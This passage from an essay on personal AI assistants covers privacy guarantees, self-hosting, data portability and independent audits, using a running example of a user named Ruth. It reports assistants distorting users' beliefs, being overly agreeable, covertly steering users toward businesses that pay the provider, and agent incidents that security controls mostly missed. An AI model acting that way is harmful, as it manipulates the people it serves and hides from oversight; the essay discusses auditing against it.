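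Software updates are a weak point for the privacy guarantee too. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Amazon's wearable assistant, Bee, addresses this by having a separate team control its public list, so that the people who ship the software can't change it unnoticed. This protects well against a rogue insider but less well against Amazon, which employs both teams. Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such guarantees are stronger than policy alone, but lists software updates among the remaining challenges. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology but warns that researchers find more vulnerabilities in it every year and that the systems for checking fingerprints do not work well at scale.

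Secrecy also makes some harms harder to find. Because Anthropic had access to the conversations, Sharma and colleagues could estimate how often Claude distorted people's beliefs. A provider that can't read any conversations can't run such a study unless users volunteer their data, and the people who depend most on the assistant may not volunteer.

### Running one's own assistant, or leaving

NVIDIA's *Best Practices* describes how to self-host OpenClaw in a sealed environment that blocks all outgoing connections unless the user has allowed them. Ruth could approve or refuse connection requests as they come up, and switch to a different model with a command. If she suspected one model favoured expensive hotels, she could give another the same task and compare the results.

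She would then be responsible for her own security. If she uses a model that runs on a company's servers, that company receives whatever her assistant sends it, including the relevant notes about Tom. If she runs a smaller model at home, her notes stay there, but the model may be worse at the work. Either way, no one checks whether the assistant has become too agreeable or is pushing her to save too much. Its instructions may not prevent this, because Ruth wrote them, and on New Year's Day she would have told it to save $700 a month.

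People who don't want to run their own software need to be able to switch assistants. Ruth stayed with an assistant that was costing her money because she valued the saving from switching at $252 and the trouble at $300. If a good export tool reduced the trouble to $200, switching would leave her $52 better off, and she would do it at once. Portability can therefore help people with present bias even when it is imperfect, and in this example it only has to remove a sixth of the trouble.

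European data protection law lets people take certain personal data to another company in a machine-readable form. The right covers data the person provided, and regulators interpret this to include records of what the person did. It does not cover what the company inferred. Ruth could take her messages, her saved goals and perhaps her history of cancelled swims. The provider might keep its summary of her, with notes such as "hates unreliable companies" or predictions of when she is likely to give in, though this may be the most useful part.

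If Ruth moved all thirty years of notes to a new assistant, it would also receive the old one's mistakes about her, and could act on an outdated picture of her values even though she had changed providers. It might be better for the new assistant to import facts, such as Tom's birthday and her allergy to penicillin, and ask her again about her goals.

### Who checks the assistant

All these safeguards need someone outside the company who can test whether they work. Vogel cites a public list of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025, of which security controls detected only 11. The median incident took 70 days to come to light. These were incidents that somebody eventually noticed, and an assistant's slight preference for shops that pay the company could go unnoticed for much longer.

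Vogel wants independent testers to confirm that assistants ask before acting, stay within their limits and disconnect fully when a user withdraws access. She argues that this testing must be continuous because the models change constantly. Such tests are fairly simple to design, since testers can check, for example, whether an email went out without permission.

To test for steering, an auditor would need more access: the standing instructions, a list of who pays the provider, and a way to run the same requests with the payments switched on and off. A duty of loyalty could give regulators a reason to demand this access, and they could use the public list in a confidential system to confirm that users have the version they tested.

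Over-optimisation is harder to audit, because a payment list and a permissions log could be in order while Ruth's savings grew and her friends stopped calling. An auditor would have to follow actual users, with their consent, and look at the parts of their lives that their goals had left out.
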